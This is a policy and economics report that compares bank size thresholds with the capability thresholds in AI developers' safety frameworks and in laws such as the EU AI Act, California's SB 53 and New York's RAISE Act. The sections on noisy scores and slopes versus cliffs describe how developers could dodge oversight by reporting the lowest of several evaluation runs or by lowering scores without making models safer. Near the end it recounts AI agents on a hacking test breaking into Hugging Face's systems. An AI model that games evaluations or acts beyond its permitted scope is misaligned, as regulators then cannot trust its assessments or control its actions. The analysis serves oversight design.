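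Fewer banks grew past $10 billion after the law. According to Liberty Street Economics (2016), the New York Fed's blog, 25 of the 167 banks just under the threshold crossed it before the law (15%), compared with 16 of 217 after it (7%). This doesn't show that the law caused the drop, because banks had other reasons to grow slowly after a financial crisis.

Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018), in *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds*, found that banks just below the thresholds grew their assets and loans more slowly and charged higher rates on some of their lending. An event study, which infers what investors expect from how share prices react to news, also implied higher net costs for banks above the thresholds. This is better evidence of avoidance, and it suggests that borrowers paid for part of it. But we cannot tell from it which rule the banks were avoiding,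 because a bank that stayed under $10 billion to keep its debit card fees would look the same as one that wanted to escape a stress test.

For a cost in dollars, Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2021), in *Watch what they do, not what they say*, used the crowds themselves. In their model a bank has to pay more for deposits as it grows, so it has a most profitable size. Take a bank that would choose $11 billion of assets but stops at $10 billion to avoid the rules. It is 9.1% smaller. It can also pay depositors less, which widens its margin on each dollar by 9.5%. Its profit is therefore 0.909 × 1.095, or 99.6%, of what it would have been. In general:

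share of profit given up = 1 − (1 + d) × e^(−d)

where d is the natural logarithm of the preferred size divided by the threshold, here 0.095. If the $11 billion bank is the largest one that still prefers to stop, crossing must cost it the same 0.4% of profit.

Alvero and colleagues used quarterly data from mid-2010 to mid-2018 to estimate how many banks bunched near the regulatory thresholds. They compared the number of banks of each size with the number expected if bank sizes followed a smooth pattern, and allowed for random swings in deposits that scatter banks around a threshold. They estimated that the rules starting at $10 billion in assets cost banks 0.41% of yearly profit (standard error 0.066%), and that those starting at $50 billion cost another 0.11%. For a bank with $50 billion in assets, the two together came to $4.16 million a year, about the pay of 52 compliance officers.

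The banks' own figures were much higher. One survey put the cost of the law at 1.8% of profits and another at 9.9%. But comparisons of banks' legal, auditing and staff expenses showed almost no increase above the $10 billion threshold. These comparisons can miss the cost because some banks avoid it by staying below the threshold, and because a higher capital requirement does not appear as an expense.

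The bunching estimate passes some sensible checks. Banks did not bunch at either threshold before 2010, or at round numbers with no rule attached, such as $20 billion and $40 billion. After Congress relaxed the law in 2018, the estimated cost fell by about half at $10 billion and almost disappeared at $50 billion.

The estimate is still the cost of a bundle of rules, minus any benefit to the bank from complying, and it does not measure whether the rules made banks safer. It also assumes that banks can shrink when it pays them to. If many could not, as with the taxpayers in Pakistan, too few banks would gather just below the threshold, and the true cost would be higher than the estimate.

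In J ÷ v, v should be what a bank earns on the last billion dollars of assets it adds, which is far less than it earns on its average billion. Banks in the sample earned an average of 1.6% of their assets, or about $16 million a year per billion dollars. Using that average as v would imply that the $10 billion rules cost a bank up to $16 million, whereas the estimate from the model is about $0.7 million for a bank of that size. A fairly cheap rule can therefore produce a visible cluster of banks just below the threshold.

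### Replacing one big cliff with several small ones

In 2019 regulators replaced the sharp increase in requirements at $50 billion with smaller increases at $100 billion, $250 billion and $700 billion. Supervisory stress tests now apply every other year from $100 billion and every year from $250 billion.

The Cleveland Fed's *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks* (2026) used data from 2016 to 2023 to compare bank sizes before and after the change. Before the change, about 75% of observations between $40 billion and $60 billion fell below $50 billion. Afterwards, that clustering weakened, and banks grew past $50 billion roughly twice as often. A new cluster formed below $100 billion, much of it around $90 billion, and a weaker one formed below $250 billion.

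So the smaller steps still produced bunching, but they did not stop banks from growing past them. Five banks crossed $100 billion after the reform, compared with four before, and four crossed $250 billion, compared with two. These numbers are very small, and bank deposits rose sharply in the same years because of the pandemic. The Cleveland Fed could not analyse the $700 billion step because only six banks came near it.

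In the bank model, even small steps lead some banks to stay just below them, because a bank gives up little profit by stopping slightly short of its preferred size. For small distances d, the share of profit it gives up is about half of d squared. If crossing $10 billion cost a quarter as much, banks with preferred sizes up to about $10.5 billion would still hold back, a range half as wide as the original. Four such steps, spaced well apart, would together affect more banks than the single cliff, although each bank would give up less to stay below a step.

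### Thresholds that stay still while the economy grows

A bank can also reach a fixed dollar threshold without becoming larger relative to the economy, because inflation and economic growth raise the value of its assets. Bowman (2026) suggested in *Modernizing supervision and regulation* that the thresholds be adjusted with nominal GDP, which reflects both. This would raise the Fed's size thresholds by 41.8%, according to Risk.net's *Bowman’s GDP-linked proposal would lift bank thresholds by 42%*, so the $100 billion threshold would rise to about $142 billion.

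In March the Federal Reserve (2026) proposed linking factors in the surcharge for the biggest banks to nominal GDP, and various other capital thresholds to consumer prices. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* reported that by 1 December the Fed was developing a broader proposal to index fixed-dollar thresholds in its own rules every five years.

The banks' trade association supports indexing, partly on the grounds that outdated thresholds lead banks to manage their size when they could be lending (Mondres, 2026, *End the static around bank asset thresholds*). Indexing helps a bank that would otherwise have drifted over the threshold. But the jump in obligations is just as large at the new threshold, so banks near it have the same reason to stay below it. Bowman also questioned whether size alone is a good measure of risk, which is a more basic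 objection than the age of the thresholds.

### When the score is noisy

A bank knows its total assets fairly precisely, but the same AI model can score differently from one run of an evaluation to the next. Suppose the errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 4 points, and the threshold is still 50.

If the developer gets only one run, noise weakens the reason to stop short. A model with a true score of 50 has an even chance of scoring above the threshold. Near the threshold, each extra point of true ability raises the chance of crossing by about 10 percentage points. In the earlier example, that adds $3 million to the expected cost, but the point is worth $6 million, so the developer keeps improving the model. With normally distributed errors, stopping short is never worthwhile if J ÷ v is less than about 2.5 standard deviations. In the example, J ÷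 v is 5 points and 2.5 standard deviations is 10 points.

This protection disappears if the developer can choose which reading counts. A model with a true score of 52 reads below 50 in about 31% of single runs. The chance that at least one of three runs falls below 50 is:

1 − (0.69 × 0.69 × 0.69) = 67%

The developer has not changed the model and has conducted every run honestly. The same calculation applies if the developer tries three equally good test setups and reports the lowest score.

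| Result the rule uses | Chance that a model at 52 reads below 50 | Chance that a model at 48 reads above 50 |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 31% | 31% |
| Lowest of three | 67% | 3% |
| Average of three | 19% | 19% |
| Highest of three | 3% | 67% |

Counting the highest of three scores lets very few models at 52 avoid the 60 days of testing, but it also imposes that testing on most models at 48, which should not need it. Averaging the scores treats both kinds of mistake equally, but nearly a fifth of the models at 52 still avoid the testing. Decisions about models this close to the threshold will often be wrong, whatever the developer does.

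Reporting the lowest of three runs reduces the testing duty less under a slope than under a cliff. The lowest of three readings is on average 0.85 standard deviations, or about 3.4 points, below the true score. At two days of outside testing per point above 40, the model with a true score of 52 should have 24 days, and this selection reduces that to about 17 on average. Under the cliff, it reduces the expected duty from 41 days to 20, and in any particular case the developer faces either 60 days or none.

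More runs help the developer under both rules. A model with a true score of 58 scores below 50 in only 2% of single runs, but with 30 runs there is about a 50% chance that at least one will fall below 50. Under the slope, the lowest of 30 runs is on average about 8 points too low, which removes 16 of the 36 days the model should have had. The slope limits the gain from each extra run, but a developer with unlimited free runs could still avoid much of its duty.

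All of this assumes that errors are independent across runs. If badly chosen tasks understate every model's ability, all the runs will score too low. Repeating the test then gives the developer less to select from, but averaging the runs does not remove the shared error.

### Why linear incentives are hard to exploit

An employer might pay a seller a $10,000 bonus for making 100 sales in a year. A seller who reaches 100 in November earns nothing from further sales until January. One who has made only 60 by then can't reach the bonus and has no reason to keep trying. One who has made 97 has reason to offer reckless discounts or persuade January's customers to sign early. A commission of $100 per sale would cost the employer the same at 100 sales, but the seller would earn $100 from each sale regardless of how many came before it.

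In *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives*, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1987) proved that, under the paper's assumptions, the best possible contract makes pay a straight-line function of total output. In their model, a worker chooses how hard to work at each moment, while luck pushes the total up and down, and the worker can watch the total and adjust. Any bend or jump in the pay schedule makes the worker try harder at some totals than at others, which requires more effort and carries more risk than steady work.

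The theorem depends on many assumptions. Luck must come in many small, independent amounts, and the worker can change the average result but not the amount of luck. Effort must have a cost in money that does not depend on past results, and the worker's dislike of risk must stay the same however much the worker has earned. The worker must also be able to adjust effort along the way. James Mirrlees had already shown that if the worker chooses effort only once, a severe penalty for very bad results can work better than any straight-line pay rule.

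Like the seller, an AI developer that tests a model repeatedly during training can see its score and change course before the result that counts, so that part of the argument carries over well. The assumption about luck does not, because a developer that picks among several runs can select a lucky one. Holmström and Milgrom were also designing pay for an employer who wants more output and values every unit equally. A regulator may be dealing with a danger that is minor up to some level of ability and then grows quickly. A straight-line rule would then be too lenient on the most dangerous models, even if it was hard to exploit.

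### A slope rewards small reductions everywhere

Suppose 40 models have scores spread evenly from 40 to 80, and a trick lowers any model's score by 3 points without making it safer. Under the cliff at 50, only the three models between 50 and 53 benefit, and together they avoid 180 of the group's 1,800 days of testing. Under the slope, almost every model avoids 6 days, so more testing is lost in total, about 230 days out of 1,600.

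The lost testing is spread differently, though. Under the cliff, three models that should have had 60 days of outside testing get none, while on the slope a model with a true score of 52 still gets 18 of the 24 days it should have had.

The cost of the trick also matters. If each day of delay costs $0.5 million, the trick is worth $30 million to a developer just above the cliff, enough to pay for rewriting its training data or hiring a dedicated team. On the slope it is worth $3 million, so an expensive trick is no longer worthwhile. A cheap trick is worthwhile for every developer on the slope, and it won't produce a cluster of scores that would alert the regulator. An auditor looking for manipulation therefore has to check how every developer runs its tests, rather than focusing on scores just below the threshold as they could under a cliff.

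Holmström and Milgrom (1991) also warn in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* that when an employer can measure only some of a worker's tasks, strong incentives on those tasks draw effort away from the rest. If a developer's obligations depended on its model's score on a hacking test, the developer could remove the particular skills the test covers and neglect dangers it does not measure. Making the obligations rise more steeply with the score would worsen this problem.

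### When a cliff pulls firms up

Firms can also start below a threshold and adjust their plans to clear it, as Bank of America and Goldman Sachs did in 2014 when they cut their planned payouts to meet the minimum leverage ratio.

American carmakers have faced this kind of threshold for decades. Under the US gas guzzler tax, a manufacturer pays nothing on a passenger car that achieves at least 22.5 miles per gallon in the official test. Just below that it pays $1,000 per car, and the tax rises in steps to $7,700 for cars below 12.5. The fuel economy labels buyers see create further thresholds because the government rounds them to whole numbers, so a car rated 24.5 is labeled 25 and a car rated 24.4 is labeled 24.

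In *Car Notches*, James Sallee and Joel Slemrod (2012) examined where cars' exact ratings fell between these cut-offs. Without manipulation, a rating just above a cut-off should be about as common as one just below. They found more cars just above than just below, for both the tax and the labels. Manufacturers evidently knew their cars' ratings to a fraction of a mile per gallon and made small changes to raise them above a cut-off.

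We cannot tell from the ratings what mileage each car would have achieved without the cut-off, or how much of the improvement drivers got on the road. But the incentive was clearly out of proportion to the benefit. Raising a car from 22.3 to 22.5 miles per gallon saves about five gallons of fuel over 12,000 miles, and it saves the manufacturer $1,000 in tax. Raising it from 22.5 to 23.5 would save far more fuel but would not reduce the tax any further.

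A cliff can still be the better tool if a regulator knows what standard it wants. Suppose a developer may release an AI model only if its safeguards block at least 95% of the attacks in a test. Release is worth $30 million to the developer, and each extra percentage point costs $6 million. Any developer that starts between 90% and 95% will improve its safeguards to reach the standard. One that starts at 80% would have to spend $90 million, so it will keep the model off the market.

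If a slope cut delay costs by $1 million for each point gained, none of these developers would improve, because a point costs them $6 million. The reward would have to exceed $6 million a point, or $210 million over the range from 60% to 95%, before any of them acted. The cliff gets developers who are close to the standard to meet it with only $30 million at stake, but it gives developers no reason to improve a model that already blocks 95%.

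## What an AI evaluation result triggers under company policies and law

A developer whose model gets a worrying result on a dangerous-capability test in December 2026 has to consult its own frontier safety framework and the law, mainly the EU's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Unlike the stress capital buffer, none of these uses a formula to turn a score into a duty, and most leave the developer to judge whether the result is bad.

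### Training compute and revenue decide only whom a law covers

The numerical thresholds in these laws are based on the computing used in training or the company's revenue. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and gives its provider extra safety duties. California's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places its heaviest duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

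New York lawmakers originally combined the 10²⁶ figure with a minimum of $100 million in computing costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The amended act still uses training compute to define a frontier model, but it uses revenue to identify "large frontier developers", according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

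These thresholds determine which models are covered, just as the $100 billion asset threshold determines which US banks take the stress tests. A bank's test result then sets its buffer. California's law covers a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations even if every test shows it to be harmless, but not one trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, even if that model could help a novice make a virus.

Compute is a reasonable way to decide coverage, because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before there is a model to test. But deciding what to do about a particular model requires a result threshold, and most of those are the capability thresholds in the companies' own frameworks.

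### The company decides whether its model has reached a threshold

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all define their capability thresholds in words. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, has four:

- a model that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapons;
- a model that can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new ones;
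- AI systems with enough access and autonomy that they could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely;
- AI systems that automate the work of top research teams or dramatically speed it up.

None of these thresholds corresponds to a particular test score. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give much detail about which evaluations it will use to decide whether a model has reached one. In October 2024, it stopped relying on tests specified in advance, because they could miss new risks or set off false alarms, and because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. Staff now weigh the available evidence and argue for a conclusion.

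The research threshold is the closest to a formula. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. The company also meets it if AI progress becomes twice as fast as both the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.

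Progress compounds, so doubling the pace squares the yearly gain. In Anthropic's example, models normally gain a factor of 9 in a year, counting both extra computing power and more efficient methods. Double the pace means two years' progress in one:

9 × 9 = 81-fold in a year

If progress would have slowed to 3-fold a year without AI help, but AI tools keep it at 9-fold, the tools have doubled the pace, since two years at 3-fold also give a factor of 9. But the threshold is not met, because 9-fold is no faster than the best earlier pace. Anthropic settled this point in July 2026, reasoning that if AI help only offsets a slowdown elsewhere, the trend may well continue at the same rate instead of accelerating.

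Two further conditions require judgement. Automation, rather than more staff or computing power, must plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even faster progress.

The company can meet this threshold by forecast, because the policy covers a doubling that Anthropic will "observe or expect". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, gives a good reason for allowing forecasts: by the time benchmarks show faster progress, the research behind it is already over. Anthropic relied on a forecast when it announced in November 2026 that it had met the threshold. But outsiders can check a forecast only if they can see what went into it.

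OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI systems that improve AI. Each area has a High threshold, for a significant increase in existing risks, and above it a Critical threshold, for a new kind of threat. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a model at the Critical level in cybersecurity can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

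OpenAI's staff run automated tests first, then more intensive studies where needed. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. The result can be inconclusive. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), for example, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical ability in an upcoming model.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, sets thresholds called critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. Early-warning evaluations are meant to alert the company before a model reaches one. The company then makes a wider assessment that ends in "explicit determinations of risk acceptability" (Google DeepMind, 2025). Version 3.1, from April 2026, added a second set of thresholds in some areas, called tracked capability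 levels. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on that version, welcomes the addition but finds that the framework still depends on internal judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

### What the company then has to do

OpenAI's framework has the most definite consequences. Before OpenAI releases a model rated High, it must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm and security controls that make the model hard to steal. A model rated Critical also needs safeguards during development. The 2025 text did not specify what would be sufficient at that level, but OpenAI committed in it to "halt further development" until it had done so.

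That is a trigger rule with two steps, though its force depends on what "sufficiently" means. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 text, argues that the sections on safeguards commit the company to little because they set no level of assurance. It also points out that only the cybersecurity thresholds trigger safeguards against the model itself pursuing the wrong goals, so the framework would not require them for a model that reached High on biology alone.

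Google DeepMind requires a safety case, a written argument with evidence that the risk is acceptably low. According to a summary by ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms and policies, an internal governance body must approve the safety case before a model can be broadly deployed. Since September 2025, Google DeepMind has also applied this requirement to large-scale internal use of models that reach its thresholds for AI research. Security requirements are a separate, graded obligation, with numbered levels matched to the model's capability. The latest version of the framework added a level called 2+.

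Anthropic separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks every frontier developer should do.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Keep up its existing protections, including filters, vetted access for exempt users and bug bounties | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
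| New chemical and biological weapons | Extend those protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on specific threats | The same argument, but covering well-funded teams, probably with security that can stop most attacks by leading state hackers |
| Sabotage by AI systems | Report on the systems' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk | A strong argument that the systems will not commit such sabotage |
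| Automated research | Ambitious security research, monitoring of all critical development work, alignment assessments, better internal attacks on its safeguards, and risk reports with outside review | Strong arguments covering state-backed attackers, malicious insiders up to the chief executive, and models with dangerous goals |

Nothing in the middle column stops Anthropic from training or releasing a model. Earlier versions of the policy promised that Anthropic would not train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. The company dropped that promise in February 2026, arguing that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace. It expects to meet the industry standard for known weapons and for sabotage, but does not guarantee that it will. For automated research, it writes that it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees" about safety.

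Anthropic promises to delay in two situations, both of which depend on its competitors. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have a model over the research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It will then hold back development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make that strong argument. Anthropic will then delay until its own safety is at least as good as theirs.

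Suppose Anthropic and two competitors are a month apart, and one competitor has weak safeguards. Neither promise applies, because Anthropic has no clear lead and not all its competitors are safe. This is also when a delay would hurt Anthropic most and when the public has the most reason to want one.

Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it is free to pause whenever it thinks fit. It has since delayed training its next model by at least six weeks (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*), although the policy did not require it to.

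### Who signs off, and how a company can depart from its own rule

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. If the case relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models already pose similar risks, they also need explicit approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board. Requiring this extra approval is sensible because a company in a close race can nearly always make that argument.

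Anthropic must also get an outside review when a risk report covers a model over the research threshold and leaves out information a reader would need to judge it. The reviewers see the omitted material and must have no financial interest in the company. Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. They can disagree with a decision but can't block it. A separate outside review, about once a year, checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether the decisions were right.

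OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations, which the company's leadership can reject. A board committee oversees the process and can reverse decisions. At Google DeepMind, internal governance bodies make the decision. According to the commentary on version 3.1, the company describes these bodies in too little detail.

OpenAI's 2025 framework also lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to the news report *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*. Before loosening them, OpenAI would confirm that the risks had really changed. It would also announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

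All three companies can also rewrite their policies. Anthropic's board must approve changes, and the company must publish each new version by the day it takes effect. It issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. In August, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its framework because models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

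Some of these changes may well be improvements, since the first drafts were guesses about models that did not exist yet. But a bank in the AI companies' position would write its own capital rule, run its own stress test and be able to amend the rule after seeing a preliminary result.

### Europe forbids going ahead unless the developer finds the risk acceptable

The EU's AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate the models, assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. It does not specify which evaluation results are unacceptable. The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a detailed way to comply. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show that it meets the duties some other way. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have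 signed.

Signatories to the code must define measurable risk tiers based at least on what the model can do. At least one tier must be above the model's current level. Signatories must also leave a safety margin for errors in the evidence and explain in advance how they will decide whether a risk is acceptable. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* follows this pattern, with tiers for the four risks the code names: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

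Signatories "will only proceed" with developing, releasing or using a model if they have determined that its risks are acceptable. Otherwise, they must first take measures such as adding safeguards and assessing the model again, or restricting, withholding or withdrawing it.

Suppose a developer requires extra safeguards before it releases any model that can complete at least 60% of the tasks in a hacking test. It allows a 10-point margin because testers may not bring out the model's full ability. A model that scores 55% is within the margin, so it also needs extra safeguards before release. The developer might add filters, repeat the assessment and conclude that the remaining risk is acceptable.

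The developer chose the 60% threshold, the margin and the test behind this verdict. A less cautious developer might have chosen 80%, and a model scoring 55% would then have needed nothing extra. The code limits this freedom somewhat by requiring developers to justify their criteria, report to the European Commission's AI Office, and normally use independent outside evaluators as well as their own staff.

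The Commission has more power over the outcome than any other authority covered here except China's. It can get access to a model and evaluate it, or appoint experts to do so. If the evaluation raises serious concern about systemic risk, the Commission can require the provider to add safeguards and, where necessary, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Officials have to decide to take any of these steps, as a British supervisor does when raising a bank's buffer, because no score triggers them automatically.

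### California and New York enforce what the developer has written

SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework must describe the thresholds the developer uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and the safeguards it applies based on its assessments. It must also describe how the developer reviews those assessments before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. The law explicitly allows several tiers of thresholds but does not set any.

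Before releasing a new frontier model, a large developer must also publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, including how far it involved outside evaluators. It also sends the state's emergency services office regular summaries of the risks from internal use. The developer therefore has to disclose a bad result in some form, but the statute does not stop it from releasing the model.

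The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Suppose a developer has written, "If a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, we will not release it until its filters block 95% of attacks in our test." If it releases such a model with filters that block 80%, it has broken the law. If it had instead written, "Our leadership will consider the results and take appropriate measures," the same release would probably be lawful, as long as the leadership did consider the results.

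A law of this kind makes companies' existing promises more reliable, but it also gives them a reason to keep those promises vague. A developer can also weaken its framework and follow the new version from then on, provided it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days of a material change.

Developers can also limit what the state can enforce by keeping their legal framework separate from their main policy. OpenAI (2026) describes its *Frontier Governance Framework* as applying the relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework, which also includes internal practices "that go beyond current legal requirements". Anthropic writes that it deals with SB 53 in separate compliance documents. The companies may do this only because the legal definitions differ from their own, but as a result California cannot necessarily enforce a promise in a well-known safety policy. A separate ban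 on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk might still apply to a developer that misdescribed what it was doing.

New York's law will work in much the same way, and Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that the amended act closely tracks California's in many respects. It requires large developers to establish and publish safety protocols, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. An office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks, will administer the law. That office and the attorney general will share enforcement, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The department also gets broad rulemaking power, Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports, so it may fill in some of what the statute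 leaves open.

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further. It would have barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The ban set no test for this, so a court would have had to decide afterwards what risk was unreasonable. Governor Kathy Hochul complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and the amendments of March 2026 removed the ban.

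### Does any country make release depend on a test?

No US federal law ties a developer's obligations to an AI evaluation result. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, comes fairly close. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme, and could not deploy those systems otherwise. The penalty would be at least $1 million a day. But release would depend on taking the test, not on passing it. The department would use what it learned to recommend permanent rules to Congress.

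*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes federal legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, embed evaluators in the companies, and set speed limits on AI systems that improve AI. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls this an early outline, and there is no bill yet.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models above a compute threshold to identify and reduce risks. It does not specify an evaluation result that blocks release.

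China has numerical pass marks, but for a different kind of danger. Before launching a generative AI service that could influence public opinion, a company must go through a security assessment and register the service. China's cybersecurity standards committee issued requirements for testing the model in 2024. In a random sample of at least 1,000 test questions, at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

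If the test has exactly 1,000 questions, 900 acceptable answers meet the first standard and 899 do not, a cutoff as sharp as CCAR's 5% minimum. The questions mainly concern forbidden political content, discrimination and violations of other people's rights. These are easier to test with a question bank than the ability to help with a weapon, which may be part of why China could set a pass mark for them.

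### The rules side by side

| Rule | Shape | What a bad result leads to | Automatic or discretionary | Who outside the company can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 | Steps defined in words | Protections, research and reports, with a delay only in certain competitive situations | Discretionary | Nobody directly |
| OpenAI's framework, version 2 | Two steps in each area | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development, or a halt | Discretionary finding, then a stated consequence that leadership can adjust | Nobody directly |
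| Google DeepMind's framework, version 3.1 | Steps for security, and a verdict on release | Tighter security, and no broad release until an internal body approves the safety case | Discretionary | Nobody directly |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Verdict, based on tiers the developer defines | No going ahead until the developer finds the risk acceptable | Discretionary, with review by the Commission | European Commission |
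| California's SB 53 | Whatever the developer's framework contains | Publication of a summary, and whatever the framework promises | Depends on the framework | Attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Whatever the developer's protocols contain | Whatever the protocols promise | Depends on the protocols | Department of Financial Services and attorney general |
| China's rules for public AI services | Verdict, with numerical pass marks for content | No registration, so no lawful launch | Fixed pass marks, then a regulator's decision | Cyberspace Administration of China |

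For dangerous capabilities, only the European rules both require a particular response to a bad result and let an outside authority enforce it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also committed to particular responses, but outsiders can hold them to those only where the same promise appears in a document that a law covers. Anthropic has committed to protections and reports at each threshold, but to a halt only when its competitors' position allows one. California and New York require a developer to publish a policy and follow it, so after a bad result the developer must do whatever its policy promises.

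No rule in the table gradually tightens its requirements as a test result worsens, partly because AI tests have no common unit of danger. What developers must do could be measured, for example in days of outside testing before a release or the number of people with access to a model, but none of these texts ties such a quantity to a test result.

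## How AI developers have acted when a model neared a threshold

If crossing a capability threshold is burdensome, a developer with a borderline model has a reason to hold the model back or to argue that it falls short. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI instead each treated a model as having crossed a threshold without proof that it had. Their later decisions are harder to interpret, because by then the thresholds could require more than extra safeguards and the companies were also changing their rules.

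### Crossing early when the consequence was safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). All its earlier models had run under weaker ones. The new protections were meant to stop the model from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and to stop criminals and other capable non-state groups from stealing it. Anthropic wrote in *Activating ASL-3 Protections* that it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed them.

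Anthropic called its decision to apply stricter protections to Opus 4 proactive, but its policy at the time left it little choice. The policy required those protections for any model that had reached the threshold or that Anthropic had not shown to be sufficiently far below it. To keep Opus 4 under the old protections, Anthropic would have had to finish showing that the model was well below the threshold.

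The jump at this threshold was also modest. Anthropic added more than 100 security controls, along with classifiers that screen the model's inputs and outputs and required a "moderate" amount of extra computing. It did not have to postpone the release. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company began preparing when its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not yet need the protections, because it expected its next models to come closer to the threshold.

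Without that preparation, a developer has a strong incentive to find that its model falls short of the threshold. Suppose the protections cost $40 million to build and $2 million a month to run. A developer that has built nothing faces both costs when its model reaches the threshold, while one that has already built the protections faces only the running cost. Anthropic lowered the cost further by reserving the right to remove the protections if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

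OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a product that can use websites and run commands on a computer. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* rates the product High for biological and chemical risk, but concedes that the company had no "definitive evidence" that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The rating was higher than that of an earlier model, o3, although *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a commentary on the release, points out that the two scored similarly on OpenAI's dangerous-capability tests. The commentary also notes that OpenAI was relying on safeguards for the first time, having previously argued that its models lacked the dangerous ability.

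OpenAI then gave GPT-5 the same rating for the same reason. Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI* that by December the company was planning as though its new models could pose a High risk and was strengthening its cybersecurity defences. The following February, it released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity.

In all these cases the developer could satisfy the rule by adding safeguards, and it had them ready. That fits the prediction that developers have little reason to avoid a threshold when crossing it adds only slightly to their obligations. But developers in doubt have not always treated a threshold as crossed. Anthropic later judged Mythos 5 to be below the threshold for new weapons, though it admitted that this judgement was much less clear than earlier ones. Fear of a ban doesn't explain that decision, because by then no threshold in Anthropic's policy could block a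 release.

### The threshold that was supposed to halt development

Reaching OpenAI's Critical threshold would have increased the company's obligations much more. OpenAI had committed to halt development of a model at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026 it had to decide whether its next model, Astra, had reached the threshold.

It did so just after a serious accident in which AI agents taking one of OpenAI's hacking tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Astra was not involved, but the break-in showed that a model could do real damage before its release.

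| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, and paused internal work on the model that did not meet new security controls |
| 18 August | Reported a two-week pause in some training, with its largest planned training run still on hold |
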